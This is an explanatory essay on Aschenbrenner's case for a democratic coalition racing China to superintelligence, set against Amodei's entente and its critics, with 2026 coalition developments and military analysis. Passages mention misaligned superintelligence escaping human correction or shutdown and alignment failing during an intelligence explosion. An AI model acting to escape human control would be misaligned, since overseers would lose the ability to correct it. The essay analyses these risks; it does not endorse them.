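# The case for a democratic coalition racing China to superintelligence

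## What did the 2024 essay argue about China and superintelligence?

Supporters of a democratic coalition argue that the United States and its allies should race China to build superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence (AI) that far surpasses human ability. They expect such AI to confer overwhelming military power, so they want democracies to build it well before the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) does and then settle terms with China from a position of strength. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a widely read version of this case in *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS*, a 165-page series of essays he published online in June 2024, two months after losing his job at OpenAI.

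### The author and his fund

Aschenbrenner was then in his early twenties. He grew up in Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated at the top of his class at 19. According to Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, he then worked at the FTX Future Fund, a charity funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, until the exchange collapsed in November 2022. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which was set up to find ways for people to control AI systems much smarter than themselves.

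OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. He said he had shared a brainstorming document on safety and security with three outside researchers, which he called normal practice at the company. He attributed his dismissal to an earlier memo warning that OpenAI's security could not stop foreign actors from stealing its secrets. OpenAI denied firing him over those warnings. Chinese theft of AI secrets became a central theme of the essay.

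Alongside the essay, Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP, to buy shares in companies that would gain from advanced AI, such as chipmakers and power suppliers. Early backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. By October 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion, and a spokesperson told Goldman that it held nearly all of Aschenbrenner's own wealth. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, reports that the fund had grown to $45 billion before it almost failed, with much of the money in memory chips and data centres and three to four dollars borrowed for every dollar of capital. When those stocks fell in July 2026, the lenders wanted more collateral, and Aschenbrenner had to sell most of the fund's public holdings to a rival, Citadel, at a discount, which left the fund with about $10 billion.

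What survived includes a stake in Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (19 November 2026) estimates the stake at $5 billion and describes talks about raising new money and borrowing again. Hedgeweek puts the fund's earlier size at more than $20 billion, well below Roytburg's figure. Aschenbrenner also has a personal tie to Anthropic. Roytburg's article appeared on the eve of Aschenbrenner's wedding to Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

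Aschenbrenner therefore stands to gain from the American build-up that he recommends. In June 2024, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* called him "not a disinterested party". Some former colleagues accused him of stoking a race with China to raise money, while his friend Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, told Goldman that Aschenbrenner was simply betting on what he believed. His belief does seem to predate the fund, since he mentions in the closing chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, that he made a large bet on the chip designer Nvidia with borrowed money in early 2023.

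### The forecast behind the argument

The chapter on China, "The Free World Must Prevail", comes late in the series and assumes the forecast made in earlier chapters. That forecast begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all cognitive work at the level of a skilled human. Aschenbrenner extrapolated from existing trends to call AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". The computing power used to train the best models was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms were adding roughly as much again. He also counted gains from "unhobbling", his term for the changes that turn a chatbot into an agent that can work by itself. Together, he thought, these would produce by 2027 another jump as large as the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4, OpenAI's models of 2019 and 2023.

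Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every cognitive task, and Aschenbrenner expected it by the end of the decade. He thought it would arrive so soon because of an intelligence explosion, the rapid progress that occurs when AI does the research that improves AI. He took the phrase from the mathematician I. J. Good, who used it in 1965.

In the chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner supposed that by 2027 the industry would have tens of millions of AI chips, each costing about a dollar an hour to run. At 2024 prices, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes, so the chips together could produce about a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, that equals the output of about 200 million people, or 100 million if half the chips are set aside for experiments.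 By comparison, a leading AI company in 2024 had a few hundred researchers. He judged that the automated workforce could make a decade of progress in algorithms, a gain of about 100,000-fold, in a single year.

He assumed that a million times more researchers would speed up progress only about tenfold, because they would all have to share the same chips for their experiments. He considered this the most serious bottleneck. Good ideas also get harder to find, but he thought automated research could grow fast enough to compensate. He estimated roughly that algorithms had improved 100-fold over four years, while the research effort at a leading company had grown perhaps tenfold. If that ratio held, each round of progress would supply more automated research than the next round needed, and progress would sustain itself. He thought an overnight intelligence explosion was implausible, and mainly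 expected about a year to pass between fully automated AI research and vastly superhuman systems.

Such speed creates a safety problem. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. The main method in 2024 was to have people rate a model's answers and train the model towards the ones they preferred. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner argued that this would stop working because nobody can rate a million lines of code in a programming language that the AI has just invented. He thought the problem was solvable, though perhaps not during an intelligence explosion that lasts less than a year.

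Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, matter in the contest with China because whoever copies them has the model. In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner called them "literally a copy of superintelligence". He praised US chip export controls, which restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, but did not expect the controls to keep China from competing.

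He expected the US government to take charge of AGI development in some form by 2027 or 2028, with the leading companies merging their efforts more or less voluntarily. He presented all of this as the single most likely outcome, and added that he had almost certainly got important parts of it wrong.

### The argument in six premises

Aschenbrenner did not number his steps. Put in order, they come to this:

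1. A lead in superintelligence is militarily decisive.
2. China can compete for that lead.
3. A Chinese win risks permanent dictatorship.
4. A treaty between near-equals to hold back would collapse.
5. Only a healthy lead, of about two years, leaves time to make superintelligence safe.
6. So a US-led coalition of democracies must win, and then offer China a deal.

The first premise is that a country that falls behind in superintelligence could not make up the loss elsewhere, as it could with a technology such as stealth aircraft. In the China chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers compressing a century of military invention into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years would then be decisive, allowing a country to overpower a rival's military, including its nuclear forces, at acceptable cost. He compares this advantage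 to the one behind the rout of Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He thinks even a few months' lead might be enough in a very fast intelligence explosion.

On the second premise, he granted that in mid-2024 the best Chinese models only matched the second tier of American ones. But he saw a clear way for China to catch up, which was to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". China adds power stations and factories much faster than the United States, and security at the American companies was so poor, in his view, that Chinese spies could take the key research findings or even the weights of a finished AGI. He expected the CCP to make an all-out attempt once it grasped what AGI would mean for national power, and he thought the United States should plan on that assumption. He did not say that such an attempt was already under way.

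### Why the dictatorship might never end

The third premise is the reason it matters so much who wins. Dictators have always needed other people to watch the population, make arrests and, if necessary, fire on crowds. Any of these people may refuse or turn on the ruler, which is how coups and some uprisings succeed.

Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would replace those people. Millions of robots under AI control could police the streets, and AI systems loyal to the ruler could assess every citizen for signs of dissent, using lie detection that hardly ever fails. Above all, one leader could have sole control of a robotic army and police force built to obey every order, and would no longer need to fear coups or uprisings. Past dictatorships could all be overthrown, but he writes that this kind of control could remove "basically all historical threats to a dictator's rule". By the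 first premise, the dictatorship could also impose its will on other countries, so rescue from abroad would be unlikely. He links this result to "value lock-in", in which one set of values could become fixed for good.

The scenario assumes that alignment works well enough for a dictator's robots to follow orders reliably, since otherwise the dictator would have to fear them too. This danger differs from the loss of control that worries many AI safety researchers, in which humans can no longer correct or stop an advanced AI system. Aschenbrenner takes both dangers seriously, though he wrote that misaligned superintelligence was probably not the biggest risk from AI.

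Aschenbrenner prefers the free world because it preserves experiment, competition and the correction of errors, which he sees as the means of finding out which values are right. He says that he believes in freedom and democracy "because I don't know what the right values are", and he thinks nobody else knows either. A permanent dictatorship would end all three, even if the dictator meant well. The same reasoning applies to anyone who holds such power, and Aschenbrenner admits that anybody would find it hard to resist using it. For the American side, he puts his hope in the constitutional tradition of the country's founders.

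He also writes, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP", and allows that the Party might behave responsibly abroad even if it had superintelligence. But he points to its record, including the mass deaths under Mao Zedong, the detention of a million Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong, censorship and surveillance at home, and the stated aim of taking Taiwan. His premise therefore requires only a fair chance that a government with this record would misuse a power that nobody could later take away, not that Beijing is planning world conquest.

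### From the danger to the strategy

Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty under which the United States and China both hold back "fanciful", because either could break out by secretly rushing to build superintelligence, and the prize would be too tempting. That leaves a race, and the fifth premise concerns the size of the American lead. With a lead of two months, he expects the United States to rush through the intelligence explosion for fear of China's, with no chance to pause if something looks wrong. With a lead of two years, it could "cash in" part of that lead, for example by stopping for six months at a critical moment or by moving a large share of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it safe.

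He also wants the lead so that new weapons can be controlled. In his view the gravest danger, judging by history, is that superintelligence will help people invent new means of mass killing, such as silent and perfectly lethal bioweapons, cheap enough for a terrorist group or North Korea. He believes that only the United States, leading an alliance of democracies, could enforce rules to keep those weapons from spreading. The deal in the sixth premise is meant to get China to accept those rules. Once China can see that it will lose, the coalition offers to leave it alone and share the peaceful benefits, and China agrees.

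The conclusion depends on all of these steps. If a lead were not militarily decisive, second place would be disappointing but bearable, as it is with most technologies. If China could not compete, there would be nobody to race, and the United States could work on safety for as long as it liked. Without the threat of permanent dictatorship, a Chinese victory would still be a heavy defeat, but later generations might reverse it, and rushing through an intelligence explosion to prevent it would be harder to justify. If a treaty could hold, it would offer both sides safety with much less sacrifice. And if a lead bought no extra safety, winning by two years would be little better than winning by two weeks, and the dangers of the technology would no longer be a reason to move fast.

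The sixth premise follows only in part from the other five. It also assumes that the democracies can act together, that the winner will actually make the offer, and that China will accept it instead of attacking while it still can. Aschenbrenner recognizes this last risk, and one of his reasons for offering the deal is to avoid a desperate Chinese attempt at sabotage.

The premises also depend on one another. The military value of a lead makes a treaty tempting to break, and it is also supposed to bring a beaten China to the negotiating table. The second and fifth premises are in tension, since China has to be close enough to threaten the United States but far enough behind to allow a two-year lead. Aschenbrenner reconciles them through secrecy. China can easily catch up while American companies remain open to spies, but if the United States secures them in time, he thinks its advantage in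 algorithms could within a few years be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger.

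## Who would belong to the coalition, and could it be trusted with the lead?

Aschenbrenner describes his US-led coalition in "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. An American government programme would build superintelligence, and a few close allies would pool their resources with it. A much larger group of countries, including dictatorships, would receive some of the benefits in return for not building their own superintelligence.

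### The American project

Aschenbrenner presents the government programme mainly as a forecast. He says he almost never favours heavy state involvement in an industry, but that working at an AI company changed his mind about this one. He imagines something like a joint venture between the AI companies, the big cloud-computing providers and the government, with a relationship to the Pentagon much like Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. Congress would approve trillions of dollars for chips and power. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.

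Besides worrying about Chinese spies, he expects commercial competition to push companies through the intelligence explosion without stopping for safety, and he does not want a chief executive to command what would amount to a weapon of mass destruction. Once the most dangerous period is over, private companies would develop the civilian uses, as Boeing did when it moved from bombers to the 707 airliner.

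In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how such a programme might work, credits Aschenbrenner with making the idea mainstream.

### The inner circle and the outer offer

Aschenbrenner models the inner circle on the Quebec Agreement, the secret pact of August 1943 in which Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt agreed to develop the atomic bomb together. Each side promised never to use it against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. For superintelligence, Aschenbrenner would include Britain because Google DeepMind is there, Japan and South Korea for their place in the chip supply chain, and NATO members and other democracies for their industry. He expects these allies to contribute talent and resources and to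 provide "helpful checks and balances".

The history of the Quebec Agreement gives some reason to doubt that last part. Britain had a formal say, and in July 1945 its representatives consented to the use of the bomb against Japan. But the agreement also let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would get from atomic energy after the war. Few members of Congress knew the agreement existed when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which stopped the sharing of nuclear secrets with other countries, including Britain. Britain gave up its right of consent in January 1948 and later built its own bomb.

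The British veto lasted less than five years. Allies who wanted a lasting say over superintelligence would need something firmer, such as a treaty ratified by the Senate or physical control of some of the computers. Physical control would be hard to get, because Aschenbrenner wants the giant computing clusters built in the United States.

His models for everyone else are Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology, and the inspections and non-proliferation treaty that came later. Countries in this wider group would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments and accept limits on uses with military potential. In return, they would share the peaceful benefits and receive a promise that no coalition member would use superintelligence to attack them. They would not have to be democracies, so "democratic" describes only the inner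 circle. Even there, the United States would lead and, if necessary, enforce the rules.

### Amodei's entente

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a similar plan in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called it an "entente strategy", after the title of a forthcoming paper from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment away from its adversaries.

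The coalition would then use its AI as both stick and carrot, gaining military superiority while offering a share of AI's benefits to any country that supports its strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated, until they too were better off accepting the bargain than competing. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. He warned that this would be very difficult to achieve, and that the triumph of liberal democracy was perhaps not even likely.

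The two plans have a good deal in common. Both men expect AI to bring military superiority, want democracies to have it first, support restrictions on chips for China, and cite Atoms for Peace as the precedent for sharing benefits. Both also assume that the coalition can control what it builds, which the physicist Max Tegmark denies in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), where he calls the entente a "suicide race". They differ on these points:

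| | Aschenbrenner | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds the AI | One US government project that absorbs the leading companies | Private companies in close cooperation with democratic governments |
| Purpose of the lead | Military security, and about two years' margin for safety work | Military security, and power to set the terms on which AI arrives |
| When rivals get an offer | Once they can see that they have lost | As the coalition grows and isolates them |
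| Autocracies' internal affairs | The coalition promises not to interfere | The coalition promotes democracy and tries to get past censorship |

The last difference matters most for China. Amodei wants to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries, and hopes that AI services that no government can block will help dissidents there. The CCP could reasonably read this as a plan to remove it from power. Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference would be easier for the CCP to accept. But his main reason for racing is that the CCP's rule could become permanent, and his deal would protect other countries from that rule while doing little for the more than a billion people who live under it.

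### What would restrain an American winner?

The robotic army and near-perfect surveillance that Aschenbrenner fears China would gain would work just as well for an American leader. If the United States had a monopoly on superintelligence, whoever commanded it could use it against Americans, whether that was the president, the official running the project or the head of a company. A president could begin with legal powers of command, then use AI to find opponents, ignore the courts and stay in office. This danger does not depend on who is president when superintelligence arrives, because one bad leader at any time would be enough as long as the power stays in one place.

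Some critics think the danger is already plain. A writer in Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, mocks Amodei for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. The writer also accuses him of handing AI to a military whose commander-in-chief had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another.

In January 2026, Amodei himself wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it was deeply unclear whether existing political systems were mature enough for the power that AI would bring. According to The Decoder, his central demand is that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and he worries that there will be too few "fingers on the button". His critics answer that Anthropic has a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and works with Palantir, a data company that helps the US immigration authorities track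 migrants. Amodei's rule is sensible, but somebody would have to enforce it against a government that held the most powerful weapon in the world.

Aschenbrenner replies that if private companies build superintelligence instead, a chief executive could plausibly overthrow the US government, and wouldn't even need employees' help because AI would have replaced most of them. The government, he argues, at least has a constitution, courts, and generals who refuse illegal orders, and these have restrained it for a very long time. Its armed forces could already kill almost every American civilian, and Americans don't deal with that danger by letting companies keep nuclear arsenals. He adds that the AI companies' special governance arrangements collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He presumably means OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and had to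 take him back within days.

This reply relies on a check that Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to remove. Generals can stop an illegal order by refusing it only if the order can't be carried out without them. Courts and legislatures also depend on human cooperation, since their decisions bind a president only while the people who carry out the president's orders respect those decisions. Two centuries of experience with human armies is therefore weak evidence about a robotic one.

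Constitutional checks would still be effective early on, while Congress controls the money and the project needs human staff. Congress could use that time to build restraints into the system itself. It could, for instance, require military AI to refuse unlawful orders, or require approval from several independent bodies for the most dangerous uses.

Aschenbrenner offers little of this kind. He wants Congress involved and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, noting that even the vice-president did not know about the Manhattan Project. He otherwise treats the chain of command as an open question and complains that hardly anyone has worked on it. The secrecy he recommends would make the question harder. Close monitoring of staff would help keep Chinese spies out, but it would also make it harder for an employee to warn the public if the president misused the system.

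Competition between American AI companies might be another safeguard, since no single firm or official would control all of the best systems. Aschenbrenner cannot use this argument, because his plan merges the companies. Amodei can, but rivals restrain a leader only while they are close behind. If a lead of a few months can be decisive between countries, it might be decisive between companies too. Companies racing one another also have less reason to stop for safety, which is why Aschenbrenner favours a merger. Merging them would make a pause easier to arrange, but it would also put more power in one place.

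The United States, however, starts from a much better position than China. China's leader already heads a one-party state without independent courts or contested national elections, and could take command of superintelligence without breaking any rule. An American president who wanted to rule for life would have to defy Congress, the courts and the voters, and many people would have a chance to resist before the robots were ready. The case for racing requires only that permanent dictatorship be less likely after an American victory than after a Chinese one, and that seems right.

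But a single government project would not necessarily reduce the overall risk. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a Chinese victory carries a 60% chance of permanent dictatorship, and an American victory carries a 10% chance if several companies share the lead. If the United States has a 70% chance of winning, the total risk is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60% = 25%.

Now suppose that a government project raises the chance of winning to 80%, but doubles the domestic risk to 20% by putting everything under one command. The total risk becomes 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 28%, which is worse than without the project, even though an American victory is still far safer than a Chinese one. On these numbers, the project is worth having only if it keeps the domestic risk below about 16%. Nobody knows the real figures, but the result depends heavily on the internal controls, which Aschenbrenner leaves for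 others to design.

### Could allies act as a check?

Allies control some things that the United States needs. Sebastian Mallaby points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* that not even the United States has an independent AI industry. It relies on Dutch lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and on chip factories in Taiwan and elsewhere in East Asia. Moving those supply chains to the United States would take years, according to *America's Superintelligence Project*.

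A speaker interviewed by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with an interest in AI risk, argues that middle-sized powers should make something the American supply chain cannot easily do without, so that they and the United States depend on each other at least a little. The speaker warns that if they focus instead on their own AI models, or shut American ones out of their markets, they risk becoming allies that Washington has little reason to consult.

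This leverage could best restrain an American leader in the years before superintelligence, while American companies are still buying chips as fast as factories can make them. It would be much weaker during an intelligence explosion that lasts about a year, because the chips already in American data centres would keep running even if the Dutch stopped selling chipmaking machines. Allies who want a say in how the United States uses superintelligence would therefore have to bargain for it in advance.

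### How much of the coalition exists in 2026?

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a May 2026 scorecard of the essay's predictions, the blogger Philipp Dubach found that most of the technology forecasts had come true or were on track, but most of the political prescriptions had not been carried out. The companies had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions of dollars in funding, and democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition. Some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines run to 2027 or 2028, so it is too early to say that all of these predictions were wrong.

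Allied cooperation has gone furthest on chipmaking equipment. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands followed the United States in restricting exports of advanced chipmaking machines, and China was the obvious target. But President Trump has since loosened American policy on the chips themselves, reversing a Biden-era policy and allowing American companies to sell AI chips to China. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei compared this to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

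RealClearPolicy's opinion article *The AI Arms Race* (2026) defends Trump's decision by arguing that Biden's restrictions pushed Chinese firms to build their own supply chain. It also accuses Amodei of protecting Anthropic's business. Whoever is right about China, the reversal is awkward for the coalition because the Dutch and Japanese gave up sales under a policy that Washington led. They have less reason to keep doing so while American companies sell to the same customers.

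The United States has its own grouping, Pax Silica, which Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg organised to secure AI supply chains. More than 20 countries supported it by June 2026, when Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands joined, according to IANS' *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). American officials committed $50 million in foreign assistance and stressed growth over restrictions. In November the United States and nine partners signed a further declaration on protecting sensitive technology. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* reports that the declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

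Pax Silica includes states that are not democracies. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* celebrates that Israel and Qatar, a monarchy, joined within 48 hours of each other in January 2026. Helberg's partnership selects members for their usefulness to the AI supply chain, and a state can be useful in that way without holding free elections.

In June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American foreign-policy institute, argued for a coalition of democracies that would pool land, electricity, capital and supply chains. It said that no single democracy, not even the United States, could build the world's AI infrastructure alone. It estimated that a one-year delay costs an American data centre more than a doubling of electricity prices would. Allies who can provide sites and power quickly are therefore valuable partners, though using their sites would mean giving up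 Aschenbrenner's wish to build the biggest clusters in the United States.

Some allies are also cooperating on AI safety, mostly without the United States. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, leaders from more than twenty countries called in September 2026 for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI systems, but France had not signed. On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain as the first countries to sign, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone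 to the list.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign the declaration. Neither did China, Google or Meta (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The signatories promised to develop a common framework for testing advanced models, share warnings about serious incidents, and give whistleblowers confidential channels. The companies also promised to have ways of shutting their models down, including during training and internal use. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked effective enforcement.

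The Paris Call also differs from the project Aschenbrenner and Amodei proposed. Its signatories describe the risks of advanced AI as "inherently global", and they make no plan to outrun China or deny it chips. Bahrain, like Qatar, is a monarchy. The Netherlands belongs to both Pax Silica and the Paris Call, so a government can work with Washington on supplies and with Paris on safety. But neither arrangement gives an ally a veto like the one Britain held until 1948 over American use of the atomic bomb.

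## Would a lead in superintelligence be militarily decisive?

Aschenbrenner's first premise is that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence would be enough to defeat even a nuclear-armed rival. Whether this is true depends on how quickly the leader could turn new inventions into working weapons, and whether those weapons could prevent nuclear retaliation.

### How research would turn into military power

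Aschenbrenner uses the twentieth century to illustrate what a century of military invention in under a decade would mean. An army would go from horses and trenches to tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and to stealth aircraft and precision bombs a couple of years after that. A rival that started late would have to fight each new generation of weapons with older ones.

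If AI can run machines that do any physical job, robot factories can build more robot factories. Aschenbrenner thinks economic growth could then plausibly reach tens of percent a year, and he pictures the leader building millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He grants that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow things down, but he thinks a lead of a few decades of ordinary technological progress would be enough, even without miraculous inventions.

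### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner compares such a mismatch to the Gulf War of 1991, when a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. He puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

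These figures match common accounts of the war, but the death tolls cover more than the 100-hour ground attack. Coalition aircraft bombed Iraqi forces for 38 days beforehand, which left many units short of supplies and ready to surrender. The 292 coalition dead include accidental deaths. Nobody counted the Iraqi dead, and some later estimates are well below 20,000. The result was extremely lopsided by any of these estimates.

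Technology alone may not explain the coalition's one-sided victory in the 1991 Gulf War. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the coalition lost so few troops because its advanced weapons met a badly trained army. Iraqi troops piled loose sand around their tanks, which showed the Americans where to aim and did not stop the shells. They also often failed to post lookouts. When analysts replayed one tank battle in a computer simulation and corrected these mistakes, American losses rose sharply. A 20-year lead in technology might therefore count for much less against a competent enemy. Aschenbrenner could answer that superintelligence would improve the leader's training and tactics as well as its weapons.

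Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition had a modest aim. It freed Kuwait and stopped, and Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another twelve years. The war shows what a technological lead can do to an army in open desert, but it is little evidence that a lead can disarm a nuclear power or bring down its government.

### How much technology does a lead buy?

If a century of progress takes a decade, technology is advancing ten times as fast as usual. A rough formula then gives the size of the leader's advantage:

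technology gap = speed-up × length of the lead

A two-year lead equals about 20 years of technological progress, which is the low end of the technology gap between the two sides in the Gulf War. A three-month lead equals only 2.5 years, and armies often fight with equipment much older than that.

| Lead | Gap if progress is ten times faster | Speed-up needed for a 20-year gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 30 years | about 7 times |
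| 2 years | 20 years | 10 times |
| 1 year | 10 years | 20 times |
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 80 times |

At 80 times the usual speed, a century of progress would take 15 months. Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of months might be decisive therefore depends on either progress far faster than a century's worth in a decade or a kind of weapon that doesn't require decades of progress. He has both in mind, and his main example of such a weapon is hacking.

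The formula also slightly overstates the lead. The rival would make two years of ordinary progress during a two-year lead, so if the two militaries started level, the gap would be 18 years. More importantly, research would probably not become ten times faster overnight. If the speed-up rose steadily from one to ten over those two years, it would average 5.5, and the leader would have made 11 years' worth of progress when the rival's own speed-up began. Spies could narrow the gap further by stealing designs that the rival would otherwise have to invent.

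*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the researchers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI development continues without an agreed slowdown. It also cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. These forecasts are about technology in general, in a situation nobody has seen. Software can improve as fast as computers can run the experiments, but a new engine or warhead also needs materials, machine tools and physical tests.

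### From invention to equipment

An invention has no military value until somebody builds it in quantity and soldiers or robots learn to use it. The United States launched its first GPS satellite in 1978, and the network was still incomplete when coalition troops used it to navigate the Iraqi desert 13 years later.

Stanford political scientist James Fearon emphasises the delay between designing a weapon and fielding it in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Even if AI produced a brilliant design for a drone swarm, people would still have to build the factories, and the armed forces would then have to make thousands of decisions about how to organise, supply and command the new units. People in different parts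 of a military have different goals and information. Fearon thinks an AI that is better at inventing weapons would not remove those conflicts, so the biggest military gains may go to the country that learns to run its defence industry far more efficiently.

The delay can use up most of a short lead. If it takes a year to turn a finished design into a large number of working weapons, then at the end of a two-year lead the leader's forces would have only the first year's inventions, or about ten years' worth of technology at the tenfold rate. With a two-year delay, they would have nothing new. The gap would still open later, because the rival would face delays of its own, but by then the rival would have superintelligence to help it find countermeasures.

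Production raises a similar problem. If the leader's economy grew by 30% a year, it would be 69% larger after two years (1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69) and almost 14 times larger after ten. A rival that began to grow at the same rate two years late would stay well behind, but it would not face the overwhelming mass of equipment that Aschenbrenner describes. The leader would gain that advantage only if it kept growing at this rate for most of a decade while the rival did not. Aschenbrenner allows for this, since he expects the leader's economy to dwarf the others "within at most a decade", but that is much longer than the lead itself.

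Governments can expand the output of particular weapons much faster than the whole economy grows. American factories made about 2,000 military aircraft in 1939 and about 96,000 in 1944. Robots working day and night might increase output even faster, and AI could also shorten the delay between design and use. The claim that a country with superintelligence could build far more weapons than its rivals is plausible if robotics advances along with AI research. It is much weaker if the country still depends on human builders and ordinary factories, as it well might in the first year or two.

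### Could the leader disarm a nuclear power?

Nuclear weapons are the hardest test of the claim because they let a country punish an enemy that has beaten its army. A state has a secure second strike if it can still retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Fearon points out that North Korea's nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion, even though its economy is tiny beside those of its neighbours and the United States. He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome may win the auction even if it is weaker.

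To escape nuclear retaliation, a leader in superintelligence would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used, intercept them in flight, or stop anyone from launching them. Aschenbrenner thinks it could do all three. Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat each approach, whether the leader had AGI or superintelligence.

**Submarines and mobile launchers.** Aschenbrenner expects better sensors and analysis to find even the quietest submarines and the trucks that carry missiles. He thinks huge numbers of drones, some the size of a mouse, could then slip in and sabotage the weapons. Fearon replies that the attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of the weapons at about the same time, through thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse under real conditions.

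Destroying every launcher requires a very high success rate against each one. Suppose that a country has 100 mobile launchers, each with one missile, and that the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per launcher, the chance rises to 90%, which still leaves a one in ten chance of losing a city. To be 99% sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.99% per launcher. If failures tended to happen together, the attacker would be more likely to destroy every launcher, but also more likely to leave many missiles intact.

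The defender can also make the search harder by building decoys, keeping bombers in the air, or hiding weapons on the seabed. If sensors could find submarines anywhere in the oceans, Fearon notes, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow. He cites Edward Geist, a nuclear strategy researcher, who argues that combining the data from so many sensors may be too hard for any computer. Fearon's argument doesn't depend on this claim, because even if a superintelligence could do the calculation, its owner would have to trust an answer that could be tested only in a real nuclear war.

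As evidence for missile defence, Aschenbrenner cites April 2024, when Israel and its partners reportedly intercepted 99% of some 300 drones and missiles from Iran. More than half were slow drones, and none carried a nuclear warhead. If 1% of 300 nuclear missiles got through, they might destroy three cities. But Aschenbrenner expects much better defences than Israel's, with robot factories building thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

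Fearon answers that attackers can keep changing the problem defenders have to solve. Hypersonic missiles can change course at random, and even a perfect predictor could not anticipate turns it has no information about. Cheap decoys increase the number of targets. A state that no longer trusts its missiles can use other means, such as uncrewed submarines or small bombs smuggled into enemy cities in advance. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

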